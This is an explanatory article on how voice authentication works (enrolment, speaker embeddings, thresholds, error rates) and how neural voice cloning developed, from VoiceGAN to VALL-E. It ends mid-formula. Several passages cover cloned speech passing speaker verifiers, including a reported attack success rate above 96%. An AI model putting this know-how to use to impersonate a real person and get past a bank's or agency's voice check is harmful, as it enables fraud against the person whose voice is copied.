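# Neural voice cloning and the reliability of voice authentication

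## How a voice is checked as proof of identity

Voice authentication uses a person's voice as evidence of their identity. Banks, tax offices and welfare agencies use it mainly on the telephone, where staff can't see the caller or inspect a document. Neural voice cloning has raised doubts about its reliability, because a neural network can generate speech that resembles a particular person's voice from a short recording. How serious the problem is depends on what a voice check measures, which is probably less than many callers suppose.

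The core of the check is speaker verification, an automatic test of whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. The caller first claims an identity, usually by keying in a customer number, and software compares the voice with that customer's record. Speaker identification compares an unknown voice with many records to find out whose it is. Speech recognition turns speech into words, whoever is talking. People use "voice recognition" for all three, which causes some confusion. *Voice authentication*, the Australian Taxation Office's guide for callers, uses "voice recognition" to mean working out what someone has said and "voice authentication" to mean confirming who said it.

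Transcription and speaker verification call for different audio. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (2026) found that a common noise-removal program made every leading verification model it tested less accurate. The paper recommends sending cleaned audio to the transcription software and untouched audio to the verifier.

### Enrolling a voice

Customers have to record a voice sample before their voice can be checked. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* describes the procedure for people who receive welfare payments through Centrelink, which the agency runs. The caller phones the usual payment line, enters a customer number, accepts the offer of a voiceprint and repeats the phrase "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. A service officer then confirms the enrolment on the line, and may ask for details from a driver's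 licence, a pension card, a bank account or a recent payment. Callers who already have a temporary PIN from an officer enter that instead.

The older proofs of identity, the documents or the PIN, link a voice to a customer, because three recordings of a sentence cannot show whose voice it is. Any mistake in checking those proofs carries over to every later voice check.

On later calls the customer enters the number and speaks the phrase when prompted. If the call goes to an officer, the officer can see that the caller used a voiceprint. On the self-service line, a caller who passes can complete several transactions without speaking to an officer. Three million customers created voiceprints and used them more than 12 million times in the 2020–21 financial year, according to Services Australia's *Making it easier to call us*.

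Much of the appeal of voice checks was that they saved time. The trade magazine CIO reported that the ATO took about 7.2 million calls a year and that agents had to verify the caller's identity in around 76% of them. Verification took up a combined 75,000 hours of agents' and callers' time a year, or roughly 49 seconds per verified call. After the roll-out, repeat callers spent 40 to 45 seconds less on the phone with an agent, so the voice check saved most of the time that verification had taken.

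Callers also forget PINs, and the usual fallback is personal questions. Under the ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026), anyone without a voiceprint must still answer several on every call. The answers are weak evidence of identity, because relatives, former partners and anyone with leaked records may know them. Biometric Update's *NIST intros new changes to federal system authentication guidelines* reported that in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes authentication rules for federal agencies, opposed passwords based on facts such as a first pet or a mother's maiden name.

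NIST states in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets", since other people can often obtain them online or without consent. A Tax Office official quoted in Government Career's *ATO voices biometric success* argued that voice is secure because thieves can copy or steal what a person knows or has, but cannot easily do the same with what a person is. NIST's argument is stronger for voices, because others can record them whenever people speak in public or post a video.

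### From a recording to a score

Suppliers publish little about how their products work. Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution*, an entry in the federal government's catalogue of its own technology, describes the Centrelink voiceprint only as a mathematical model based on spectrogram analysis. Research systems, however, follow a fairly standard and well-documented design.

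A spectrogram is a table of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) uses a typical layout. The software takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound, measures its energy in 80 frequency bands, then moves forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. Three seconds of speech therefore yield about 300 slices and 24,000 numbers. Many of those numbers depend on the words, the microphone or the room, and would differ if the same person spoke again an hour later.

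A neural network reduces this table to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for recordings of the same speaker. In Li and colleagues' system, the list has 256 entries regardless of the recording's length. The network first computes features for every slice. A pooling step then summarises them across the whole recording, giving some slices more weight than others.

Developers train the network to identify the speakers in labelled recordings of thousands of people, and it learns from these examples which features of a voice to use. Many recent systems make this task harder by requiring each recording's embedding to be closer in angle, by a set margin, to its own speaker's direction than to any other speaker's. After training, the developers discard the step that names speakers and keep the part that computes embeddings. That part also works for people who were not in the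 training data, so a bank can enrol a new customer in a minute without retraining the network.

At enrolment, the embedding becomes the customer's voiceprint, the stored numerical description of that person's voice. Where there are several recordings, the system can average them. *CBW* (2025), a paper on protecting collections of speech data, gives the formula:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

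Here $f$ is the network, $\mathbf{x}_1$ to $\mathbf{x}_n$ are the enrolment recordings and $\mathbf{v}$ is the voiceprint. For a Centrelink caller, $n$ would be 3 if the agency's supplier uses this method. Averaging reduces the effect of chance sounds in any one recording, such as a cough or a passing truck.

When someone later phones and claims to be that customer, the same network computes an embedding $\mathbf{e}$ from the new speech. The system then compares $\mathbf{e}$ with $\mathbf{v}$, most often by cosine similarity:

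$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{e}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so the score depends only on the angle between them. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, with invented lists of two numbers, a voiceprint of (3, 4) and a new embedding of (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while an embedding of (4, −3) scores 0. Angle is a natural measure here because training with a margin already arranges speakers by angle.

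Many systems adjust this raw score before using it. Some recordings score rather high against almost everybody, perhaps because of a noisy line. The competition entry in *Text-Dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024* (2026) corrects for this with a method called S-norm, which rescales the score based on how the same recordings compare with a panel of other speakers.

The operator sets an acceptance threshold, and the verifier accepts any caller whose similarity score is at or above it. The score measures resemblance, so a score of 0.70 does not mean a 70% chance that the caller is genuine.

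### Set phrases and ordinary conversation

Centrelink's check is text-dependent, meaning the caller must speak particular words. A text-independent check works on whatever the caller says, so it can run in the background while the caller explains a problem to an agent. The ATO has used both kinds. Its app prompted users for the same "In Australia" phrase, while its call centre established identity through natural conversation, according to Biometric Update's *Voice biometrics improving Australian Taxation Office call center service*.

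Recordings of a set phrase are easier to compare because the words match, so the remaining differences have more to do with the speaker. A few seconds of speech may then be enough. Otherwise, short samples often yield unreliable embeddings, as *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) notes. Conversation provides more speech but gives less control over what is said. *From One Stolen Utterance*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, tested open-source verifiers that used about 30 seconds of speech to enrol each person.

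The choice also affects training. A network built to handle any speech usually does poorly on set phrases, according to *Text adaptation for speaker verification with speaker-text factorized embeddings* (2025), so developers collect recordings of many people speaking the same phrase, such as "OK Google". Centrelink's first system used both approaches, statistically combining the results of a text-dependent product from the software company Nuance and a "voice-only" system from QUT, an Australian university, according to iTnews' *Centrelink boosts self-service with voice biometrics*.

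A text-dependent system can check both that the voice matches the customer's and that the speaker said the required phrase. Checking the phrase blocks a recording of the customer saying something else. The phrase does not work as a password at Centrelink, because every customer says the same sentence, which the agency publishes on its website.

### Two kinds of mistake

The same person never produces exactly the same sound twice, and different people sometimes sound alike, so any threshold will produce some mistakes. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that the verifier refuses, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that it accepts. NIST calls closely related measures the false non-match rate and the false match rate.

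An invented example shows how reducing one increases the other. Ten genuine customers phone, and their calls score 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.44. The lowest score might come from someone with a heavy cold on a bad line. Ten impostors, each claiming to be a customer, score 0.47, 0.35, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.02.

| Threshold | Genuine callers refused | False rejection rate | Impostors accepted | False acceptance rate |
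|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 (score 0.44) | 10% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 1 of 10 (score 0.44) | 10% | 1 of 10 (score 0.47) | 10% |
| 0.42 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 1 of 10 (score 0.47) | 10% |

No threshold classifies all twenty calls correctly, because one impostor scored higher than one genuine customer. At a threshold of 0.45, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 10%, which is the equal error rate. Researchers like this measure because it summarizes a verifier's accuracy in one number without requiring them to agree on a threshold.

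The equal error rate is a poor guide to where a service should set its threshold. In this small sample 0.45 is the worst of the three settings, since 0.50 refuses no more customers and lets no impostor through. Some researchers do place the threshold at the equal-error point. *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on shielding recordings from voice cloning, goes through the sorted scores and chooses the one at which the two rates differ least. A bank, however, has more to lose from accepting an impostor, who may empty an account, than from wrongly refusing a customer, who can try again or answer questions. Operators therefore usually choose a threshold that keeps false matches rare, as NIST observes, and put up with more refusals.

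When Centrelink introduced its voice authentication service, iTnews reported that about 1% of customers on a typical system cannot authenticate by voice. Centrelink kept PINs and passwords available. The ATO tells callers that its system can still verify them when they have a cold, when their emotional state has changed, or after their voice has aged. It also lets them delete an old voiceprint and record a new one as their voice changes.

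Published accuracy figures vary so widely that a single number for "voice biometrics" means little. The most popular test uses VoxCeleb1, a set of more than 100,000 YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports that the equal error rate on VoxCeleb1's original test list fell from 8.8% with an older statistical method to 0.8% with the ECAPA-TDNN neural network. Li and colleagues reduced it to 0.12%.

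Telephone speech is harder to verify because it carries a narrower band of frequencies and the network compresses it. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) reports results from NIST's 2024 speaker recognition evaluation, which mixed telephone calls with sound from videos, in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. The six main systems had equal error rates between 7.59% and 14.40%, and fine-tuning the best of them on longer stretches of speech lowered its rate to 6.47%. An earlier-stage version of that model had a rate of 2.42% on the celebrity clips. The evaluation was deliberately difficult, with some comparisons across languages, so a bank whose customers repeat one English sentence should expect lower error rates than these, but not as low as 0.12%.

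Error rates are higher still for very short speech. The best result on live traffic in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* was an equal error rate of 30.57%. Real-time voice agents have to judge who is talking from fragments of speech, which a telephone bank does not. But the model that led the paper's controlled benchmark by more than a point fell behind two others on the live calls, which is a reason for caution about laboratory rankings in general.

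### Impostors who do not try

All of these figures assume that the impostor is not trying to sound like the target. To measure false acceptances, testers usually take a recording of one person talking in their own voice and score it against another person's voiceprint. The standards term for this is a zero-effort impostor attempt.

This is the right test for accidental confusion between strangers, and it can be strict. NIST does not permit voice as a biometric, but for those it does permit, it requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, measured with zero-effort attempts. Establishing such a rate takes tens of thousands of comparisons, so the ten impostors above could not do it. In the same guidelines, NIST warns that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks" and gives this as a reason for never relying on a biometric alone.

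Even a modest likeness between speakers raises the error rate when nobody is imitating anyone. The equal error rate that Li and colleagues measured rose from 0.12% to 0.55% on VoxCeleb1's hard test list, which pairs people of the same sex and nationality.

Suppose that, in the invented example, someone plays the verifier a clone of a customer's voice, and it scores 0.70. It would pass at all three thresholds in the table. The equal error rate would still be 10%, because the clone was not among the impostors used to calculate it. Raising the threshold to 0.71 would reject the clone, but also six of the ten genuine customers. A stricter threshold works well against strangers, who score low, but poorly against a good imitation, which scores in the same range as the customer.

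In *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of verification attempt, or trial. In a target trial, the real customer speaks; in a nontarget trial, another person speaks naturally; and in a spoof trial, the speech is fake. Ordinary speaker verification deals with the first two. Systems conventionally handle spoof trials with a separate synthetic-speech detector, which classifies speech as human or machine-made, because the cosine formula does not test for this.

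Services Australia tells callers that its system can detect someone who is pretending to be them or using a recording of their voice, but it gives no figure. Supporting that claim would take an attack success rate, which is the share of deliberate attempts with cloned speech that a check accepts. This rate can differ greatly from the false acceptance rate and the equal error rate, neither of which could support the claim. Wang and colleagues attacked open-source verifiers with cloned speech and reported a success rate above 96%. One of those verifiers is based on ECAPA-TDNN, which has an equal error rate of 0.8% on celebrity clips.

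## From image style transfer and face reenactment to imitated voices

Some of the methods behind early neural voice cloning came from image software. In 2015 researchers found a way to make photographs look like the work of famous artists, and by the end of 2017 others had adapted that method and its successors to recorded speech. Research on faces in video took place during the same period. The press often reported the face and voice research together, although the two shared fewer methods than this implied.

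### Content and style in a picture

Neural style transfer combines the content of one picture with the look of another. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) rendered a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen, Germany, in the styles of several paintings, including van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They used a convolutional neural network already trained to recognise objects. Such a network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter responds to a particular pattern. Early layers respond to fine detail and later ones to larger structures.

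The responses in one layer form a table $F$, where $F_{ij}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $j$. If two images produce similar tables in a late layer, they show much the same objects in the same arrangement, even where individual pixels differ. The content loss measures how far the new image is from the photograph, whose table is $P$:

$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(F_{ij}-P_{ij}\right)^2$$

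Style needs a measure that ignores arrangement, since the aim is to copy van Gogh's brushwork and colours without copying his village. Gatys and colleagues used the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of filters responds at the same places:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Suppose one filter's responses at three positions are 2, 0 and 1, and another's are 1, 0 and 3. Their entry in the Gram matrix is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×3 = 5. Shuffling the three positions leaves the entry at 5, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where. The style loss sums the squared differences between the painting's Gram matrices and the new image's over several layers.

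The full method minimises a weighted sum of the two losses by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels, leaving the network unchanged. Putting more weight on style brings out van Gogh's textures but makes the riverfront harder to recognise. Gatys and colleagues conceded that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", and that usually no image matches both perfectly.

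### Treating a spectrogram as a picture

Like a greyscale image, a spectrogram is a grid of numbers, so a network designed for images can process it. Speech also seems to have content (the words) and style (the speaker's voice), much as images do. In *Audio Style Transfer*, Grinstein, Duong and colleagues (2017) suggested this division and tried style transfer on several kinds of sound. They gave spectrograms to the type of image-recognition network that Gatys and colleagues had used, with three copies of each spectrogram as the red, green and blue channels.

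The results were "extremely noisy". A one-layer network with random, untrained filters did better, and so did a hand-built model of human hearing. With speech as the style and piano music as the content, the speaker seemed to hum the tune, but the speech sounds were lost. This loss matters less in music, where *Neural Style Transfer for Audio Spectrograms* (Verma and Smith, 2018) used a similar approach to give a singing voice the tone of an instrument.

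Huzaifah and Wyse (2019), in *Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio*, explained much of the difficulty of applying image methods to sound. A cat is still a cat if it moves to another corner of a photograph. A sound can move along a spectrogram's time axis without changing character, but moving it along the frequency axis alters it. For example, if a note with energy at 100, 200 and 300 hertz is shifted up by 50 hertz, the new frequencies are 150, 250 and 350. These are no longer multiples of the lowest frequency, so the tone changes as well as the pitch. Image filters treat both directions alike. They also detect patterns among neighbouring points, whereas a voice spreads its energy over separate bands that other sounds may overlap.

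Another problem is that the Gram matrix sums over the whole recording, so it discards the timing of sounds. This does little harm with crackling fire or breaking waves, but a speaker's manner lies partly in cadence and speaking rate, which the matrix largely misses. When Huzaifah and Wyse restyled a man's speech with other sounds, including a crowing rooster, the output took on the new tone but kept the rhythm of the speech. The original voice was still faintly audible in the background.

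Sound also needs a step that images do not, because a spectrogram must be converted into a waveform. The spectrogram lacks phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle, so software must estimate it. Listeners may easily hear errors that are hard to see in a spectrogram. Huzaifah and Wyse made four versions of one restyled recording that all looked plausible as spectrograms, yet some sounded noisy or distorted. A plausible spectrogram of speech is therefore weak evidence that anyone could understand the audio.

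### Conversion there and back

Voice conversion, the speech counterpart of image style transfer, changes the voice in a recording while keeping the words. It is older than neural style transfer. Most systems learned from parallel recordings, in which two people say the same sentences, and used software to line up the matching moments. Such recordings are laborious to collect, and alignment errors degrade the converted speech.

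Image researchers faced a similar shortage, because nobody has a photograph of exactly what Monet saw when he painted a scene. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, got around this with CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections, such as Monet's paintings and landscape photographs. It belongs to a family called generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which pair a generator with a discriminator. The generator $G$ converts an item $x$ from the first collection. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an item is a genuine member of the second collection, whose items are $y$. Training pursues two opposed goals:

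$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_y[\log D(y)]+\mathbb{E}_x[\log(1-D(G(x)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the collection. Training updates the discriminator to better distinguish real items from generated ones, and updates the generator to make its output harder to distinguish from real items.

This adversarial training only ensures that the output looks as if it belongs in the second collection. A generator could turn a photograph of a harbour into a convincing Monet of a different scene. In speech, it could turn "three one five" into a fluent "two two nine" in the right voice. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a second generator to convert the output back, and penalised any difference between the result and the original. They called this cycle consistency and compared it to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which human translators had long done to check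 their work. The idea was later carried over from images to speech.

*Learning to Discover Cross-Domain Relations with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2017) presented a similar model, DiscoGAN, in the same month. One of its demonstrations changed the apparent gender of faces in photographs and left most other features alone.

About eight months after CycleGAN was introduced for images, Kaneko and Kameoka (2017) adapted it to voices in *Parallel-Data-Free Voice Conversion Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. They trained it on 81 sentences from one speaker and 81 different sentences from another, and added a penalty for altering speech that was already in the target voice. Zhu and colleagues had used the same penalty to preserve colours in pictures. In speech, it helped preserve the linguistic structure, which tended to collapse without it. Nine listeners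 rated the converted speech as more natural than the output of an older statistical method, even though that method used parallel recordings and twice as much data.

*CycleGAN-VC2* (2019), which describes an improved version of CycleGAN-VC, names computer vision as the inspiration for the method. *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (2020) calls the use of CycleGAN a milestone for conversion without parallel recordings. But *Nonparallel Voice Conversion with Augmented Classifier Star Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), by some of the same researchers as *CycleGAN-VC2*, recalls that the effect of cycle consistency on speech had been far from obvious. Converting speech to another voice and back could in principle have preserved the wrong features.

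### VoiceGAN

In *Voice Impersonation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gao, Singh and Raj (2018) set out to extend image style transfer to speech. Their model, VoiceGAN, adapts DiscoGAN. One generator converts a spectrogram $x_A$ from group A into $x_{AB}$, which should pass for group B. A second converts $x_{AB}$ back into $x_{ABA}$. The model also converts spectrograms from group B to A and back, and each group has its own discriminator.

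The round trip alone leaves a loophole, because the first generator could garble the words in some regular way that the second reverses. Gao and colleagues added a term to keep the words in place:

$$L_A=\alpha\,d(x_{ABA},x_A)+\beta\,d(x_{AB},x_A)$$

The function $d$ measures the difference between two spectrograms. The first term penalises differences between the original and the result of converting it to the other voice and back. The second penalises large differences from the original after a single conversion, because the details that distinguish one speech sound from another lie largely in how energy varies across frequencies. The second term also works against conversion, since leaving the recording unchanged would minimise it. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strongly each term counts.

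Length was another obstacle. DiscoGAN worked on images of 64 by 64 pixels, but utterances vary in duration, and forcing them to a fixed size would destroy much of a speaker's style. The generator could already handle any length because its filters slide along the input, but the discriminator's last layers needed a fixed number of values. The researchers therefore added a pooling step that reduces each filter's output to a single number, however long the recording, much as speaker verifiers do when they compute an embedding. An additional discriminator checked the style of the original, converted and reconverted speech. The spectrogram was then turned into sound with the Griffin-Lim method, which estimates phase by repeated correction.

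The modest test used TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digits from 326 speakers: 111 men, 114 women, 50 boys and 51 girls, who each read 77 sequences. "Style" meant gender. A separate classifier, trained on 800 utterances, assigned all of the converted speech to the intended gender. The ratio of speech to noise, measured in 40 random samples for each type of recording, averaged 55.6 and 52.9 decibels for the two sets of original recordings and 49.6 and 49.9 for the converted ones, a fairly small loss of quality.

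The VoiceGAN paper calls its samples "extremely convincing", but it reports no listening test, no measure of whether the digits remained intelligible, and no test against a speaker verifier. A classifier can label a voice female even if it doesn't resemble any particular woman's, and a bank's check depends on that resemblance. VoiceGAN is good evidence that a method for images could change a broad trait of a voice, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a clone would pass as a customer.

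### Faces that follow another person

Face reenactment gives a person in a video someone else's expressions. Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2020), in *Face2Face*, a paper they first presented in 2016, did this live with an ordinary webcam and videos from YouTube. Their software describes the shape of a face as a sum:

$$\text{face}=\text{average face}+\text{identity}+\text{expression}$$

The software uses 80 numbers to describe a face's identity and 76 to describe its expression. For each frame of video, it adjusts its estimates until a computer-drawn face matches the real one. It keeps the target's identity, computes a new expression from the source actor's movements, and draws the result over the target's face. It fills in the inside of the mouth with the best-matching image from elsewhere in the target's video. The system ran at about 28 frames per second on a desktop computer with a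 powerful graphics card.

Face2Face used no neural network. It relied on a statistical model of faces, numerical optimisation and stored pictures of mouths, none of which has a counterpart in VoiceGAN. Like voice conversion, it kept the person's identity fixed and changed what they appeared to do. Voice researchers did not need face research to arrive at this idea, because voice conversion had always aimed to separate the speaker from the words. Both fields also depended on samples. If the target video was short or the person hardly moved, Face2Face had too few mouth shapes to choose from.

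Researchers began to use neural networks when they started animating the mouth from sound. In *Synthesizing Obama*, Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next, on 17 hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses. The network converted audio into mouth shapes, with a delay of 200 milliseconds because people often open their mouths before they make a sound. Conventional graphics methods then rendered the mouth and blended it into existing footage. The system used recordings of Obama's own voice and faked only the picture.

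*ObamaNet* (Kumar, Sotelo and colleagues, 2018) faked both voice and video from typed words. A text-to-speech network produced the voice, a second network predicted the mouth shapes, and a third filled in the mouth area of each frame. The paper describes all three modules as neural, but preparing the training data still required a conventional speech-analysis program and an off-the-shelf detector of facial landmarks. The third network came from the same line of image research as CycleGAN, but the researchers found that they could leave out the adversarial training. By 2019 Thies had also moved to neural methods. *Neural Voice Puppetry* (Thies, Elgharib and colleagues, 2019) used one network to turn audio into movements of a 3D face model and neural rendering to produce the final frames.

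### VoCo, Lyrebird and the early warnings

Most people who heard about voice imitation in these years did so through product demonstrations. In November 2016, Adobe's Zeyu Jin previewed VoCo, an audio editor that could add words a speaker had never recorded, at the company's annual conference. Kaufman (2016), in *Adobe Project VoCo Audio Editor Offers Photoshop-Like Tools*, reported that Princeton University was a partner in the project. On stage, Adobe changed "I kissed my dog and my wife" to "I kissed Jordan three times", according to HuffPost UK's *Adobe's 'Photoshop For Voices' Can Change The Words*.

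VoCo, which Adobe never released, needed about 20 minutes of someone's speech. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) explained that VoCo built a model from the speaker's phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, but did not mention neural networks. VoCo therefore belongs in this history more for the reaction it provoked than for any known link to style transfer.

Much of that reaction concerned evidence. Eddy Borges Rey, a media lecturer at the University of Stirling, told the BBC that such tools made it hard for lawyers and journalists to rely on digital recordings. ChannelNews repeated his remarks in *First There Was Photoshop, Now Adobe has VoiceShop*. Adobe proposed to watermark the output, but The Register warned that people might then dismiss a genuine recording because it had no watermark.

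In *Adobe Just Broke Voice Authentication*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2016) imagined someone recording a stranger in a café and using an imitation of their voice to enter a home or workplace protected by a voice check. The title overstated the evidence. Adobe had only shown an edited sentence to an audience, and 20 minutes is a lot of speech to record from a stranger in a café.

Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, cut the sample to one minute in 2017. Several of its staff also worked on ObamaNet. Security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that the system needed a lot of sample speech, while *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, in Scientific American, reported the one-minute figure. The two accounts probably refer to different stages. The network first learned from hours of speech by several people. It could then adapt quickly to a new voice because, as co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson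 put it, "different voices share a lot of information". Current generators take the same principle much further.

Lyrebird advertised itself with an invented conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, heard a buzz and a slight robotic quality in the voices, but no breaths or lip smacks. He thought convincing real-time copies were still a few years away. Even so, Scientific American warned that the technology might undermine voice-based verification, and Lyrebird acknowledged on its website that people could use it to assume someone else's identity.

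Schneier (2017), in *Forging Voice*, worried less about forged recordings than about live forgery on the telephone, where an attacker could pose as someone the victim knew. "We use people's voices to authenticate them all the time," he wrote, which is true of a relative answering the phone as well as a bank's software. Axios reported on Lyrebird and Face2Face together as tools of impersonation. In May 2018, IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces* listed text-to-speech and style transfer as the two main techniques for fabricating audio and video, and warned that a synthetic voice could deceive devices that recognise voiceprints.

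These writers were reacting largely to clips that companies had produced for human listeners. Later in 2018, researchers took up the separate question of whether cloned speech would also pass a speaker verifier, in a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference.

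## How neural networks generate speech in a chosen person's voice

Whether cloned speech can pass a speaker verifier depends partly on what the generator has learned about voices. Published generators follow four main designs, which differ mostly in how they represent speech before converting it to sound. The example for all four is the sentence "The parcel arrives on Tuesday", which takes about two seconds to say.

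*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) classifies voice generation methods by their input. Text-to-speech takes text, voice conversion takes another person's speech, and voice cloning takes text and a description of the target's voice. Voice conversion can also imitate a particular person, so for authentication it is another form of cloning.

### One sample at a time

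Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At 16,000 samples a second, the example sentence is a list of 32,000 numbers. At Google DeepMind, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, trained a neural network to predict such a list one number at a time. They adapted it from PixelCNN, which generates images pixel by pixel, so here too a method for pictures came first. WaveNet treats the probability of a whole recording as a product of smaller predictions:

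$$p(\mathbf{x})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the samples, and the vertical bar means "given". For a recording of three samples, the product is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given both. If these were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the recording would have a probability of 0.18. Training adjusts the network until real speech gets high probabilities. To generate speech, the network computes a probability for each of 256 possible sound levels, and software draws one level at random according to those probabilities. That level becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

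Without extra input, WaveNet produced fluent babble of invented words. To make it say specific words, the researchers gave it an additional input $\mathbf{h}$, so that it modelled $p(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{h})$. For the example sentence, $\mathbf{h}$ would describe the speech sounds, their durations and the pitch. The English version was trained on 24.6 hours of one professional speaker's recordings. Listeners rated its naturalness at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for the best older system and 4.55 for real recordings.

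Another version of WaveNet learned 109 voices at once and used a label for each speaker to select which voice to produce. The labels covered only speakers in the training set, so WaveNet could not clone a stranger's voice. But adding speakers improved the model's predictions, which suggests that it reused what it had learned about one voice for the others.

### Text plus a description of the speaker

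Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2018) replaced the label with a speaker embedding in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*. Because a network can compute an embedding for anyone, the system could attempt voices that were not in its training data. The researchers trained its three parts separately.

Given a five-second recording of the target, the speaker encoder splits it into overlapping 0.8-second windows, computes an embedding for each, and averages the embeddings into a single list of 256 numbers. The person can be saying anything, and the recording doesn't need a transcript.

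A synthesiser then turns "The parcel arrives on Tuesday" into phonemes and predicts a spectrogram slice by slice, using the embedding as an additional input throughout. It produces 80 numbers for every 12.5 milliseconds, or 12,800 for the whole sentence. Another person's embedding would give the same words a different pitch, different resonances and, to some extent, a different speed.

Finally, a vocoder converts the spectrogram into an audible waveform. VoiceGAN used a phase-estimation formula for this step, whereas Jia and colleagues used a WaveNet. The predicted spectrogram already contains the details of the voice, so their vocoder does not receive the embedding.

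Listeners compared clones of unfamiliar speakers with real recordings of the same people and rated their similarity at 3.28 out of 5, between "moderately similar" and "very similar". This was well below the 4.67 for two real recordings of one person, but above the 2.25 for recordings of two people of the same gender. On a second collection of voices, training the encoder on 18,000 people instead of 1,200 raised the similarity score from 2.23 to 3.03.

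### Continuing a recording

The second design has no speaker encoder. It treats speech as a kind of text, and cloning as continuing that text in the same voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design with a Microsoft model called VALL-E.

VALL-E depends on a neural codec, a program that compresses audio into codes and converts them back into sound. The codec represents each seventy-fifth of a second with eight codes, each drawn from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code corrects some of the remaining error. The two-second example sentence becomes a table of 150 rows and eight columns, or 1,200 codes.

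The model learns to predict such a table, $\mathbf{C}$, from the phonemes $\mathbf{x}$ and the codes $\tilde{\mathbf{C}}$ of a short sample of someone's voice:

$$p(\mathbf{C}\mid\mathbf{x},\tilde{\mathbf{C}})$$

It handles the first column in order, using WaveNet's factorisation with codes in place of samples:

$$p(\mathbf{c}\mid\mathbf{x},\tilde{\mathbf{c}})=\prod_{t}p(c_t\mid c_1,\ldots,c_{t-1},\tilde{\mathbf{c}},\mathbf{x})$$

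In this formula, $c_t$ is the first code in row $t$, and $\tilde{\mathbf{c}}$ is the first column of the sample's table. Generating the first column for the example sentence takes about 150 predictions, compared with WaveNet's 32,000. A second network fills in the other seven columns, one whole column at a time.

To clone a voice, VALL-E receives three seconds of the target's speech, a transcript of that speech and the text of a new sentence, such as "The parcel arrives on Tuesday". It generates the new sentence as a continuation of the recording. In the 60,000 hours of audiobooks it was trained on, recordings nearly always continued with the same reader in the same room, so the most likely continuation is in the target's voice. VALL-E reproduced the echo and emotion of a sample for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues withheld the sample from VALL-E's first network, the proportion of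 wrong words did not change, but speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

The original VALL-E model sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. A later version, described in *VALL-E 2* (2024), made generation more stable and reached human parity on two standard collections of recordings.

### From noise to speech

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until speech remains. Flow matching, a closely related method, learns a more direct route. *X-Voice* (2026), a system for cloning a voice across 30 languages, sets out the route as a straight line from noise $x_0$ to a real spectrogram $x_1$:

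$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

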